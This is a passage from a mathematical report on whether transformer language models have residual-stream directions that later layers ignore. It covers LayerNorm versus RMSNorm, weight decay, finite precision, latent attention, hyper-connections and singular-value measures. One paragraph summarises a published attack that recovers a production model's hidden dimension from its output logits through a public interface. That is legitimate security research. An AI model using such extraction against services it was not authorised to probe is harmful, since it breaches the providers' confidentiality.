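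The same argument covers momentum and weight decay, because they too leave the weights unchanged when the step size is zero. It shows that the result holds for almost every choice of step sizes, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular schedule. The example with $\eta = 0.5$ shows why some such restriction is needed.

Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and the square root is not analytic at $v = 0$. The argument would work if $\epsilon$ were inside the root. With the standard form, or with gradient clipping, the update is only piecewise analytic, and any piece that contains no point with zero step sizes would need its own example. So premise 3 is very plausible for Adam, the optimiser that matters most, but this argument doesn't quite prove it.

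### Weights that take finitely many values

Computers store weights with finite precision. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m* repository lists half-precision storage for the final weights, so each weight has 16 bits and at most 65,536 possible values. Only finitely many models can be stored in this format, so the set of them has measure zero. We therefore can't tell whether a stored model is rank-deficient just from knowing that the set of rank-deficient models also has measure zero.

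Training has the same problem. According to a copy of Pythia's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI trained all the models in mixed precision with 16-bit floating-point formats. A rounded gradient step maps one finite set to another. It can send many starting points to the same result, and the Jacobian argument doesn't apply to it.

The natural substitute for "measure zero" is a small probability. Mathematicians have studied the most extreme case, a square matrix whose $n^2$ entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Such a matrix is singular if two of its rows or columns agree up to sign. Tao and Vu, in *On the singularity probability of random Bernoulli matrices*, note that this alone gives a probability of at least about $n^2 2^{1-n}$. Upper bounds took decades to approach this figure. Komlós showed that the probability tends to zero, Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi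 brought it down to the order of $0.999^n$, and Tao and Vu to $0.958^n$ and then further. Tikhomirov (2018), in *Singularity of random Bernoulli matrices*, settled the question with

$$P(\text{singular}) = \bigl(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1)\bigr)^n,$$

where $o(1)$ is a term that tends to zero as $n$ grows. For $n = 768$, the estimate from matching rows and columns is about $10^{-225}$, although an asymptotic theorem can't certify this as an upper bound at any particular size.

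Similar results hold for other entry distributions. Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020), in *Sharp invertibility of random Bernoulli matrices*, let each entry be 1 with a fixed probability $p$ below one half and 0 otherwise. The leading term of the singularity probability is $2n(1-p)^n$, roughly the chance that one of the $n$ rows or $n$ columns contains only zeros. *On the singularity probability of discrete random matrices* (2009) extends the bounds to matrices whose entries have different distributions from one another and to matrices in which many rows are not random.

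Square matrices are the hard case, and the unembedding is far from square. For a tall matrix, an elementary bound works at any size. Suppose the entries are independent and none takes any one value with probability above $q$. Take a hyperplane (a subspace of dimension $d - 1$) and a row of the matrix. At least one coordinate of the hyperplane's normal vector is nonzero. Once the row's other entries are known, only one value of the entry at that coordinate puts the row in the hyperplane, so this happens with probability at most $q$. If the rank of the matrix is below $d$, then some $d - 1$ rows span a subspace that contains the other $N - d + 1$. Adding up over all choices of those $d - 1$ rows gives

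$$P(\operatorname{rank} M < d) \le \binom{N}{d-1} q^{\,N-d+1}.$$

The exponent is the codimension from the earlier count, 49,490 for GPT-2 small's unembedding. With random signs, $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the bound is below $10^{-13{,}000}$. Even if each entry took its most likely value 90% of the time, the bound would be below $10^{-540}$. Coarse rounding is therefore very unlikely to make a tall random matrix lose rank.

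Nikolaou and colleagues also used prompts to test coarse rounding on trained models. They quantised the weights of three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters to 8-bit integers and to 4-bit floating-point numbers, and no two prompts collided. The smallest distance between last-token vectors in the final layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. As with the unrounded models, these results don't rule out a lost direction.

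The entries of a trained matrix are not independent, so the probability bound doesn't strictly apply to them. The finite-precision objection is right about the word "generic", but finite precision also lets a computer check the rank of any one stored model's unembedding exactly. Every finite half-precision number is a whole multiple of $2^{-24}$, so multiplying the unembedding by $2^{24}$ gives a matrix of integers. One can then pick 768 rows and compute their determinant modulo a prime. If the remainder isn't zero, neither is the determinant, which proves that the matrix has full rank.

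### Special solutions and weight decay

Another objection is that training lowers the loss rather than changing the weights at random, and weights with a low loss could well be special. For example, if the loss is $\theta^2$ everywhere, gradient descent with $\eta = 0.25$ halves $\theta$ at every step. From any nonzero starting point, $\theta$ converges to zero, which is a single point and so has measure zero, but $\theta$ is never zero after finitely many steps. Premise 3 is limited to finitely many steps because it would be false for the limit.

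Some training methods do reach special values in finite time. Pruning sets chosen weights to exactly zero. Soft thresholding, a step in many methods for finding sparse solutions, moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. This sends a whole interval of weights to one point, as the step with $\eta = 0.5$ does. If either method removed the same direction from every read-in matrix, the joint kernel would contain that direction exactly. Plain gradient descent with weight decay has no operation like these.

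Weight decay is still the most plausible way for an ordinary training run to approach a null direction. At each position, the gradient of a read-in matrix $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the normalised stream vector that $W$ multiplies and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Wx$. A gradient step thus changes $Wv$ by a multiple of $x^\top v$. If every $x$ in training is perpendicular to $v$, then $Wv$ receives no gradient, and weight decay of strength $\lambda$ gives

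$$Wv \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,Wv.$$

After $T$ steps with step sizes $\eta_t$, the factors multiply to approximately $\exp(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t)$.

Pythia's 160-million-parameter model illustrates the scale of this decay. PromptLayer's *pythia 160m* page lists a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-4}$, and Hugging Face's *pythia 70m* model card lists 143,000 training steps for all Pythia models. If the rate stayed at its peak, the step sizes would sum to 85.8. A schedule that drops below the peak gives a smaller sum and so less decay. A common schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, for a sum of about 47. The table shows the fraction of $Wv$ that would remain under each schedule, for two common strengths of weight decay.

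| Learning rate | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| At its peak throughout | 0.42 | 0.00019 |
| Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak | 0.62 | 0.0089 |

With the weaker decay, the component hardly shrinks. With the stronger one, it shrinks by a factor of at most about 5,300, so a weight that started at 0.02 would end no lower than about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. It would remain nonzero in half precision, where the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. At the peak rate, such a weight would take around 220,000 steps to round to zero.

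The calculation assumes that weight decay acts separately from the gradient update, as in AdamW, a variant of Adam. It also assumes that a gradient with no component along $v$ produces an update with none. The second assumption holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which can give the update a component along $v$ unless $v$ lies along a coordinate axis. Adam would therefore probably disturb the decay in most directions before it got this far.

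Suppose nothing disturbs the decay. An unembedding with 50,000 rows and random initial weights of about 0.02 stretches a unit vector $v$ to a length of about 4.5. The strongest decay in the table reduces that length to 0.0008, and ten times as many steps would reduce it to about $10^{-37}$. In exact arithmetic the kernel is trivial in all three cases. The measure-zero argument shows only that the smallest singular value isn't zero, and gives no lower bound on its size. Jain and colleagues show that the smallest singular value of their random matrices is below $t/\sqrt{n}$ with probability at most a constant times $t$, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $n$. Their proof depends on independent entries, so for a trained model the smallest singular value has to be measured.

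## Exact exceptions from normalisation and matrix shapes

The argument that full rank is generic applies to weights that can vary freely, so it can't rule out a null direction that an architecture has whatever its weights are. LayerNorm gives GPT-2 and Pythia one such direction. Some other architectures have many more at certain sites, because the matrices downstream have too few rows.

### The mean direction

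LayerNorm subtracts from a vector $x$ the mean $m(x)$ of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

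Add the same number $c$ to every coordinate of $x$. The mean rises by $c$, so the numerator becomes

$$x + c\mathbf{1} - (m(x) + c)\mathbf{1} = x - m(x)\mathbf{1},$$

which is what it was before. The variance depends only on this difference, so it doesn't change either, and $\mathrm{LN}(x + c\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LN}(x)$ exactly.

The mean direction $\mathbf{1}$ is exactly ignorable at every site in GPT-2 and Pythia, because every read goes through a LayerNorm. The induction from the first section therefore works with $\mathbf{1}$ in place of $v$, without setting normalisation aside. If we add $c\mathbf{1}$ to the stream, all later sublayers write the same vectors as before, and the difference stays in the stream until the final LayerNorm removes it.

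This holds in exact arithmetic. In half precision, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so adding 2,048 to every coordinate of a vector whose coordinates are around 1 would round away most of its detail.

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that the gains and biases can't restore the deleted component, because they are the same for every vector while the component differs between vectors.

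### Folding the normalisation into the weights

Let $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean, and write $\sigma(x)$ for the denominator of LayerNorm. A read-in matrix $W$ with bias $b$ computes

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, W \operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\, P\, x + (W\beta + b).$$

Folding replaces $W$ by $W' = W\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)P$ and $b$ by $W\beta + b$. As Stolfo and colleagues explain, one multiplies each column of $W$ by its gain and then subtracts each row's mean from that row. After folding, the division by $\sigma(x)$ is the only operation left between the stream and the weights.

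Since $P\mathbf{1} = 0$, every folded matrix maps the mean direction to zero, although the raw matrix may not. With two coordinates and gains of 1, the identity matrix has rank 2, but folding turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1 and maps $(1, 1)$ to zero. In the same way, the raw stack of GPT-2 small can have rank 768, while the folded stack has rank at most 767.

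It probably has exactly that rank. If $W$ has full rank and no gain is zero, then $W'v = 0$ requires $Pv = 0$, which holds only for multiples of $\mathbf{1}$. The MLP input matrices of GPT-2 small have full rank (see the section on counting). So unless some gains are exactly zero, the joint kernel at every site with an MLP ahead is only the mean direction.

Folding also matters because each LayerNorm has its own gains, so matrices that follow different LayerNorms receive differently stretched versions of the same stream vector. If two raw matrices from different layers share a kernel vector, it corresponds to a different stream direction for each, and neither direction need be in the other folded matrix's kernel. The search for a shared null direction should therefore use the stack of folded matrices. The mean direction is in the kernel of every folded matrix because LayerNorm subtracts the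 mean before it applies the gains. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes this subtraction as a projection onto a hyperplane, which the gains then stretch and tilt.

### RMSNorm

Llama and Qwen, two more recent families of language models, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and subtracts nothing:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2/d + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma.$$

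Adding $c\mathbf{1}$ to the input of RMSNorm changes the numerator by $c\mathbf{1}$ and the quantity under the root by $2c\,m(x) + c^2$, and these changes do not cancel. For example, take $x = (1, -1, 0)$, with gains of 1 and $\epsilon = 0$, and add 1 to each coordinate to get $(2, 0, 1)$. LayerNorm maps both vectors to $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$. RMSNorm maps the first to $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$ and the second to $(1.55, 0, 0.77)$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) identifies RMSNorm's lack of invariance to recentring as the main difference between the two operations.

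The folded matrix in an RMSNorm model is $W\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)$, without the factor $P$, and it can have full rank $d$. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, therefore works with 767 directions in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, whose width is 768, but with all 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Xu also uses the fact that one can rewrite any RMSNorm model of width $d$ as a LayerNorm model of width $d + 1$ with exactly the same logits. The extra dimension makes up for the one that LayerNorm discards.

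Whether a model ignores a direction does not depend on how large a component its stream vectors have along it. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the stream vectors and the mean direction. In six of the models, two of which use RMSNorm, the average angle was within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, it was 101.5 degrees, which puts about 4% of a vector's squared length along the mean direction. They conclude that mean subtraction is redundant at inference time, since there is usually almost nothing to subtract.

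On ordinary text, that seems right for most of these models. But the two kinds of model still respond differently to intervention. Adding an arbitrarily large multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ to Pythia's stream doesn't affect the prediction, while adding it to Llama's stream would swamp everything else there.

The missing dimension can be detected from outside a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected the logit vectors that a model produced for many prompts and computed their singular values. LayerNorm's bias shifts all outputs off the origin, so they still span $d$ dimensions. Subtracting the average logit vector removes this shift. The $d$-th singular value then dropped for GPT-2 and Pythia but not for LLaMA. It also dropped for ada and babbage, two OpenAI models whose outputs the researchers could obtain only through a public interface.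 To check for false positives, they tested Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, and found no drop.

### Every other direction changes the scale

The folded matrices do not include LayerNorm's division by $\sigma(x)$, which depends on the length of the whole centred vector, including any component that the matrices map to zero.

Suppose that $v$ lies in the kernel of every folded matrix downstream but not along the mean direction. Removing the mean from $v$ changes none of the reads, so we can assume that its coordinates sum to zero. Let $\tilde{x} = Px$ be the centred stream vector. Ignoring $\epsilon$, we have $\sigma(x) = \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. After we add $v$, the read by a folded matrix $W'$ is, before biases,

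$$\frac{W'(x + v)}{\sigma(x + v)} = \frac{W'x}{\sigma(x + v)} = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x} + v \rVert} \cdot \frac{W'x}{\sigma(x)}.$$

So every matrix after this LayerNorm receives its old input multiplied by the same factor. If $v$ is orthogonal to $\tilde{x}$ and has the same length, then $\lVert \tilde{x} + v \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \tilde{x} \rVert$ by Pythagoras, and each input is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

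For a four-coordinate example, let $x = (1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0, 1, -1)$, and let the folded matrix have the single row $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, which maps $v$ to zero. LayerNorm with gains of 1 and no biases turns $x$ into $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$ and $x + v$ into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Adding $v$ therefore lowers the read from 2.83 to 2.

In an attention sublayer, queries and keys both shrink. If the same thing happens at two positions, the attention score between them halves (again before biases), which spreads attention more evenly. In an MLP sublayer, the neurons respond nonlinearly to their smaller inputs. In both cases the sublayer writes a different output, so the induction from the first section fails at the first read.

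The effect is simpler after the last layer, where all logits shrink by the same factor, apart from the constant contribution of the bias. Their order stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. For example, if a model gives 88% to one of two tokens and 12% to the other, their logits differ by 2. A factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$ reduces the difference to 1.41 and changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that regulate confidence this way, as described in a later section.

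A small change in a kernel direction barely affects the reads if it is orthogonal to the stream vector $\tilde{x}$. Adding a kernel vector $v$ that is orthogonal to $\tilde{x}$ and $t$ times as long multiplies the reads by $1/\sqrt{1 + t^2}$. They shrink by about 0.5% when $t = 0.1$, but fall to about a tenth of their original size when $t = 10$.

"Exactly ignorable" means that changes of any size have no effect, and no direction except the mean direction can meet that standard in a LayerNorm model of this design. To see why, let $v$ be any vector that isn't a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, whether or not it lies in a kernel, and add $cv$ to the stream at one position. Then let $c$ grow without limit. The inputs to all later sublayers stay bounded because LayerNorm fixes their length before the gains, so these sublayers can write only bounded vectors. Eventually $cv$ dominates the stream at that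 position, and the final LayerNorm's output, before gains and biases, tends to

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{Pv}{\lVert Pv \rVert}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the text. If $v$ were exactly ignorable, the logits would not change as $c$ grew, so they would already equal their limiting values, and the model would make the same prediction after every text. With RMSNorm, the same reasoning applies to every nonzero $v$, including $\mathbf{1}$, so a useful RMSNorm model of this design has no exactly ignorable direction.

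This argument holds for weights of any rank and doesn't involve counting rows. Counting rows is a way to answer a narrower question about normalised models, which is whether some directions act only through the scale. To separate the two routes, one can hold the divisor at its original value while changing the stream. Stolfo and colleagues call the remaining effect the direct effect and compare it with the total effect, in which the divisor varies as usual. Xu also holds the divisor fixed for the main results, then repeats the measurements with the divisor recomputed. When the divisor is fixed at every later normalisation, the original proof applies again, and directions in the joint kernel of the folded stack have no effect at all. The same is true of models without normalisation, such as the GPT-2 variants that Baroni and colleagues produced.

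### Zero gains

A gain of exactly zero removes a coordinate from a normalisation's output. In an RMSNorm model, if $\gamma_j = 0$, then column $j$ of $W\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)$ is zero for every matrix $W$ that reads that output, so coordinate axis $j$ lies in the kernel of all these products. Each further zero gain adds another axis to the shared kernel.

This is enough for a joint kernel after the last layer, where only the final normalisation remains. At an earlier site, every later normalisation would need zero gain for the same coordinate. Even then, the coordinate would affect each normalisation's divisor.

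In a LayerNorm model, a single zero gain adds no null direction. The coordinates of a centred vector sum to zero, so any one of them is determined by the others. With three coordinates and gains $(0, 1, 1)$, for instance, the matrix receives the second and third coordinates of the centred vector, and the first is minus their sum. If $k \ge 1$ gains are zero, the kernel of $\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)P$ has $k$ dimensions, including the mean direction. The kernel therefore has one dimension when one gain is zero, the same as when none are.

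Gains that start at 1 are unlikely to reach exactly zero during training, for the reasons given in the section on genericity, but pruning or coarse rounding could produce zeros. Some gains come close to zero, as in the two Qwen3 models that Xu examined. These belong with the discussion of measured singular values.

### The shift that softmax ignores

Adding the same number $a$ to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The softmax function computes the probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the common factor $e^a$ cancels.

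A stream vector $v$ with $W_U v = a\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ now has one entry per token, therefore affects the logits but not the probabilities. Such vectors are the null vectors of the centred unembedding, which is formed by subtracting the average row from every row. Since the centred rows sum to zero, this matrix has rank at most $V - 1$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Through the unembedding, the probabilities thus depend on at most $V - 1$ dimensions of the stream.

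Xu removes the shared shift and LayerNorm's mean direction, which leaves a matrix of 50,304 rows and 2,047 columns for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The matrix still has about 25 times as many rows as columns. The lost condition matters only when the vocabulary size is close to the stream width.

### A vocabulary smaller than the stream

Interpretability researchers often train small transformers on artificial tasks, where the vocabulary can easily be smaller than the width. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model has a 128-dimensional stream, four attention heads of 32 dimensions each, 512 MLP neurons, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no LayerNorm. Its unembedding has one row for each of the 113 possible answers.

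The joint kernel at each site depends on how many rows are still downstream:

| Site | Rows downstream | Kernel dimension in general position |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 384 + 512 + 113 = 1,009 | 0 |
| Between attention and the MLP | 512 + 113 = 625 | 0 |
| After the MLP | 113 | 15 |

The 15 dimensions after the MLP are a minimum for any weights, because a matrix with 113 rows has rank at most 113. All 15 are exactly ignorable because the model has no normalisation and therefore no scale effect. If the unembedding has rank 113, some vector raises all the logits equally, so 16 dimensions leave the probabilities unchanged.

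The 512 neurons read these same dimensions one step earlier, so attention can use them to pass information to the MLP. The contents of these dimensions stop affecting the answer only after the MLP.

The same count applies to any model with $V < d$. With the width of GPT-2 small and a vocabulary of only 256 tokens, one per byte value, the unembedding after the last layer would have a kernel of at least 512 dimensions. If the model had RMSNorm or LayerNorm, these dimensions would still affect the scale of the logits.

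### Attention through a narrow compression

While generating text, a transformer normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reduces this with multi-head latent attention. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, a matrix $W^{DKV}$ first compresses the attention input $h_t$ into a short vector,

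$$c_t^{KV} = W^{DKV} h_t,$$

and the model computes the keys and values of all heads from $c_t^{KV}$. The queries come from a second compressed vector, produced by a matrix $W^{DQ}$. A small separate key carries information about position.

Only the compression matrices and the matrix for the positional key belong in the stack, because the matrices that expand the compressed vectors don't read the stream directly. The stream of DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 dimensions. The compressed vectors have 512 dimensions for keys and values and 1,536 for queries, and the positional key has 64. One attention sublayer therefore adds $512 + 1{,}536 + 64 = 2{,}112$ rows to the stack, so at least 5,056 dimensions of the stream are read by none of its heads.

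DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, but having many heads doesn't eliminate the shared null directions. Multiplying out the two steps gives head $i$ the value matrix $W^{UV}_i W^{DKV}$, where $W^{UV}_i$ is the head's part of the expansion. Each of these matrices maps the kernel of $W^{DKV}$ to zero, much as the planes in the earlier book example all contain the spine.

The MLPs close this gap because they read the stream at its full width. In most layers, DeepSeek-V3 splits the MLP into 257 experts with 2,048 neurons each. One expert processes every token, and the model selects eight of the other 256 for each token. A single expert's input and gate matrices have 4,096 rows in total, so they also leave part of the stream unread. But the nine experts active for a token have 36,864 rows between them, more than five times the width of the stream. If these matrices are in general position, they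 share no null direction.

So although each attention sublayer has a large exact kernel, the joint kernel before any MLP is trivial. After the last MLP, only the unembedding remains. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so in general position the joint kernel is trivial there too. By the chain of inclusions from the first section, a trivial kernel at this last site implies a trivial one at every earlier site, even without the MLPs.

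### Streams in several copies

A more radical change is to widen the stream without widening the matrices that read it. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) replaces the single stream with $n$ parallel streams of width $d$, all of which start as copies of the token's embedding. At each position, the state is then a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. In the notation of this report, one sublayer computes

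$$X' = HX + b^\top F(aX).$$

The row vector $a$ holds $n$ coefficients that combine the streams into one ordinary input of width $d$. The function $F$ is the attention or MLP sublayer with its normalisation, $b$ distributes its output over the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H$ mixes the streams with one another. This design is appealing because it enlarges the state with little extra computation. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes that the attention and MLP layers, which account for most of the computation, still have inputs and outputs of the original width.

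After the last sublayer, the model adds up the $n$ streams, normalises the sum and applies the output layer. Any change to the streams at this point therefore leaves the output unaffected if its $n$ rows sum to zero, such as adding a vector $v$ to one stream and subtracting it from another. These changes form a space of $(n - 1)d$ dimensions, which is three quarters of the state's dimensions when there are four streams.

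These directions are exactly ignorable, even though the model has normalisation. The proof that ruled this out for a single stream relied on a large enough change dominating the input to the final normalisation. Here the change cancels in the sum before the normalisation acts, so neither the input to the normalisation nor its divisor changes.

At earlier sites, the answer depends on whether the coefficients are fixed after training or computed afresh for each token. Suppose first that they are fixed. Each sublayer still ahead then reads one combination of the streams, and the final sum is one more. Every new combination removes $d$ dimensions from the kernel, until there are as many independent combinations as streams. For four streams and RMSNorm, in general position, this gives:

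| Sublayers still ahead | Kernel with fixed coefficients | Kernel with coefficients computed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3d$ | $3d$ |
| 1 | $2d$ | 0 |
| 2 | $d$ | 0 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from two facts. *GHC* (2026) explains that the dynamic version predicts $a$, $b$ and $H$ from the whole state, flattened into one long vector and normalised. If the coefficients $a$ vary enough between inputs to include four linearly independent sets, then a change that is invisible on every input must vanish in all four combinations and is therefore zero. The matrices that predict the coefficients also read all $nd$ dimensions, but they have only $n$ rows each for $a$ and $b$ and $n^2$ for $H$, or 24 in total for four streams.

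Recent models mostly follow a constrained variant of the dynamic version. *mHC* (2025) requires $H$ to be doubly stochastic, so its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to one. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists mHC-lite and KromHC as further variants with the same constraint. The language model Motif 3 uses a modified form of mHC with four streams (*Motif 3*, 2026), and *xHC* (2026) also gives four as the number of streams at which mHC is practical on a large scale. If such a model adds its streams at the end, as the original design does, the $3d$ dimensions after the last sublayer remain.

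Because the columns of $H$ sum to one, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams. A change to the streams that sums to zero before mixing still sums to zero afterwards, so it can reach the final output only if some sublayer, or one of the matrices that predict the coefficients, reads it on the way.

Mixing can also erase information, which an ordinary residual connection never does. A $4 \times 4$ matrix $H$ whose entries are all $\tfrac{1}{4}$ is doubly stochastic, but it replaces all four streams with their average and deletes every difference between them. A change to those differences then survives only if the current sublayer reads it. An exactly singular $H$ is as exceptional as any other singular square matrix, and it cannot occur in the variant that *GHC* calls Identity Hyper-Connections, where $H = I$.

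*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and don't carry over directly to these models. For example, the joint kernel's stacked matrix needs $nd$ columns instead of $d$, and with dynamic coefficients no fixed matrix describes what a sublayer reads. *Depth Memory* (2026) treats the widened state as a memory, in which $b$ determines where a sublayer's output is stored and $a$ determines what a later sublayer retrieves. In those terms, the kernel after the last sublayer consists of stored content that the final sum cannot retrieve.

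## From exact rank to numerical rank

Genericity makes a shared null direction very unlikely, apart from those built into the architecture, but the later layers can still read a direction arbitrarily weakly. To see how close trained weights come to having a shared null direction, we need continuous measures and the values to expect from them by chance.

### Why exact rank is the wrong quantity

A stored matrix has an exact rank, and the modular determinant from the section on genericity can certify it. Unfortunately, rounding has usually raised that rank already. The matrix

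$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

maps $(1, -3)$ to zero. Rounding to two decimals replaces $1/3$ by $0.33$, so the determinant becomes $0.01$ and the rank rises from 1 to 2. Golub, Klema and Stewart (1976), in *Rank Degeneracy and Least Squares Problems*, argue for this reason that exact rank is not very useful when the entries carry errors. Small errors will almost certainly turn a rank-deficient matrix into one of full rank. Exact full rank in stored weights is therefore weak evidence about the weights before rounding.

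The rounded matrix still shrinks the old null vector $(1, -3)$ from length 3.16 to length 0.01. This shrinkage shows up in the singular values but not in the rank.

### Distance to the nearest deficient matrix

Let the $N \times d$ matrix $M$ have singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, with $N \ge d$. The smallest, $\sigma_d$, is the minimum length of $Mv$ over all unit vectors $v$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, it is also the distance from $M$ to the nearest matrix with a nonzero kernel, measured in the spectral norm (the largest singular value of the difference).

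To prove this, suppose $M + E$ maps a unit vector $v$ to zero. Then $Ev = -Mv$, so $\lVert E \rVert \ge \lVert Mv \rVert \ge \sigma_d$. To attain this bound, let $v$ be the unit vector that $M$ stretches least, let $u$ be a unit vector with $Mv = \sigma_d u$, and take $E = -\sigma_d uv^\top$. Similarly, $\sigma_{r+1}$ is the distance to the nearest matrix of rank $r$ or less. The rounded 2 × 2 matrix above has $\sigma_2 \approx 0.0030$, slightly less than the rounding error of 0.0033 that separates it from a matrix of rank 1.

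The condition number is $\sigma_1/\sigma_d$. Its reciprocal, $\sigma_d/\sigma_1$, is the distance to the nearest rank-deficient matrix divided by the largest singular value. The reciprocal is more convenient here because it is zero exactly when the matrix has a nonzero kernel.

Numerical rank is the number of singular values above a stated threshold. It equals the lowest rank of any matrix within that distance of $M$. Golub and colleagues point out a weakness: a slight increase in the threshold can lower the count. They therefore attach two numbers to a numerical rank $r$, with

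$$\sigma_r \ge \delta > \varepsilon \ge \sigma_{r+1},$$

so that every threshold from $\varepsilon$ up to, but not including, $\delta$ gives the same answer. The matrix $P$ that subtracts the mean is one of their examples, in a different notation. It has $d - 1$ singular values of 1 and a single 0, so its numerical rank is $d - 1$ at any threshold below 1. If instead each singular value is half the one before, there is no wide gap anywhere. In that case the numerical rank mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

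Two other quantities have "rank" in their names but say little about a kernel. The stable rank is

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The effective rank, in a common definition, is the exponential of an entropy:

$$\operatorname{erank}(M) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Both measure how evenly the spectrum is spread. They equal $d$ when all singular values are the same and fall towards 1 as one value comes to dominate. The table compares two matrices with 768 columns, one of which has a nonzero kernel.

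| | 767 singular values of 1 and one of 0 | 767 singular values of 1 and one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the kernel | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest singular value | 0 | 1 |
| Condition number | infinite | 100 |
| Numerical rank at threshold 0.5 | 767 | 768 |
| Stable rank | 767 | 1.08 |
| Effective rank | 767 | about 510 |

The stable and effective ranks are lower for the matrix without a kernel. The condition number is infinite exactly when there is a kernel, but a large finite value may only mean that $\sigma_1$ is large. The smallest singular value is the safest of these quantities for studying null directions.

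Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used stable rank because their random matrices almost surely have full rank, which makes the exact rank uninformative. They studied a single softmax attention layer with random weights and orthonormal inputs. The stable rank of the matrix of inner products between its output vectors tends to 1 as the number of tokens grows. This "rank collapse" happens because one direction outgrows the others, so it can occur in a matrix with no null direction.

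### One well-conditioned matrix is enough

Let $M$ be a stack of matrices $W_1, \dots, W_m$, and let $\sigma_{\min}(W_i)$ be the length of the shortest $W_i v$ over unit vectors $v$. (For a matrix with fewer rows than columns, such as one head's query matrix, this is zero.) For every unit vector $v$,

$$\lVert Mv \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert W_i v \rVert^2 \ge \sum_i \sigma_{\min}(W_i)^2.$$

Choosing the $v$ that makes the left side smallest gives

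$$\sigma_{\min}(M)^2 \ge \sum_i \sigma_{\min}(W_i)^2.$$

So if one MLP input matrix stretches every unit vector by a factor of at least 1, every stack that contains it does too. This is the quantitative form of the earlier remark that one matrix of rank $d$ makes the joint kernel trivial. Removing layers from the stack can only lower the smallest singular value or leave it unchanged, so the site after the last layer has the smallest value of all sites.

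The inequality is an equality only if all parts are weakest in the same direction. For example, stack

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{on}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has a smallest singular value of 0.1, so the inequality guarantees that the stack's is at least 0.14. The true value is about 1.005, because the direction each matrix shrinks most is one the other preserves well.

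The largest singular values obey the opposite inequality, $\sigma_{\max}(M)^2 \le \sum_i \sigma_{\max}(W_i)^2$. Dividing this by the inequality for the smallest singular values shows that the stack's condition number is at most the largest condition number among its parts, although it can be much larger than the smallest. For example, if we stack the identity matrix on a matrix with singular values 100 and 0, the smallest singular value of the stack is at least 1, but the condition number is about 100.

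### What random matrices look like

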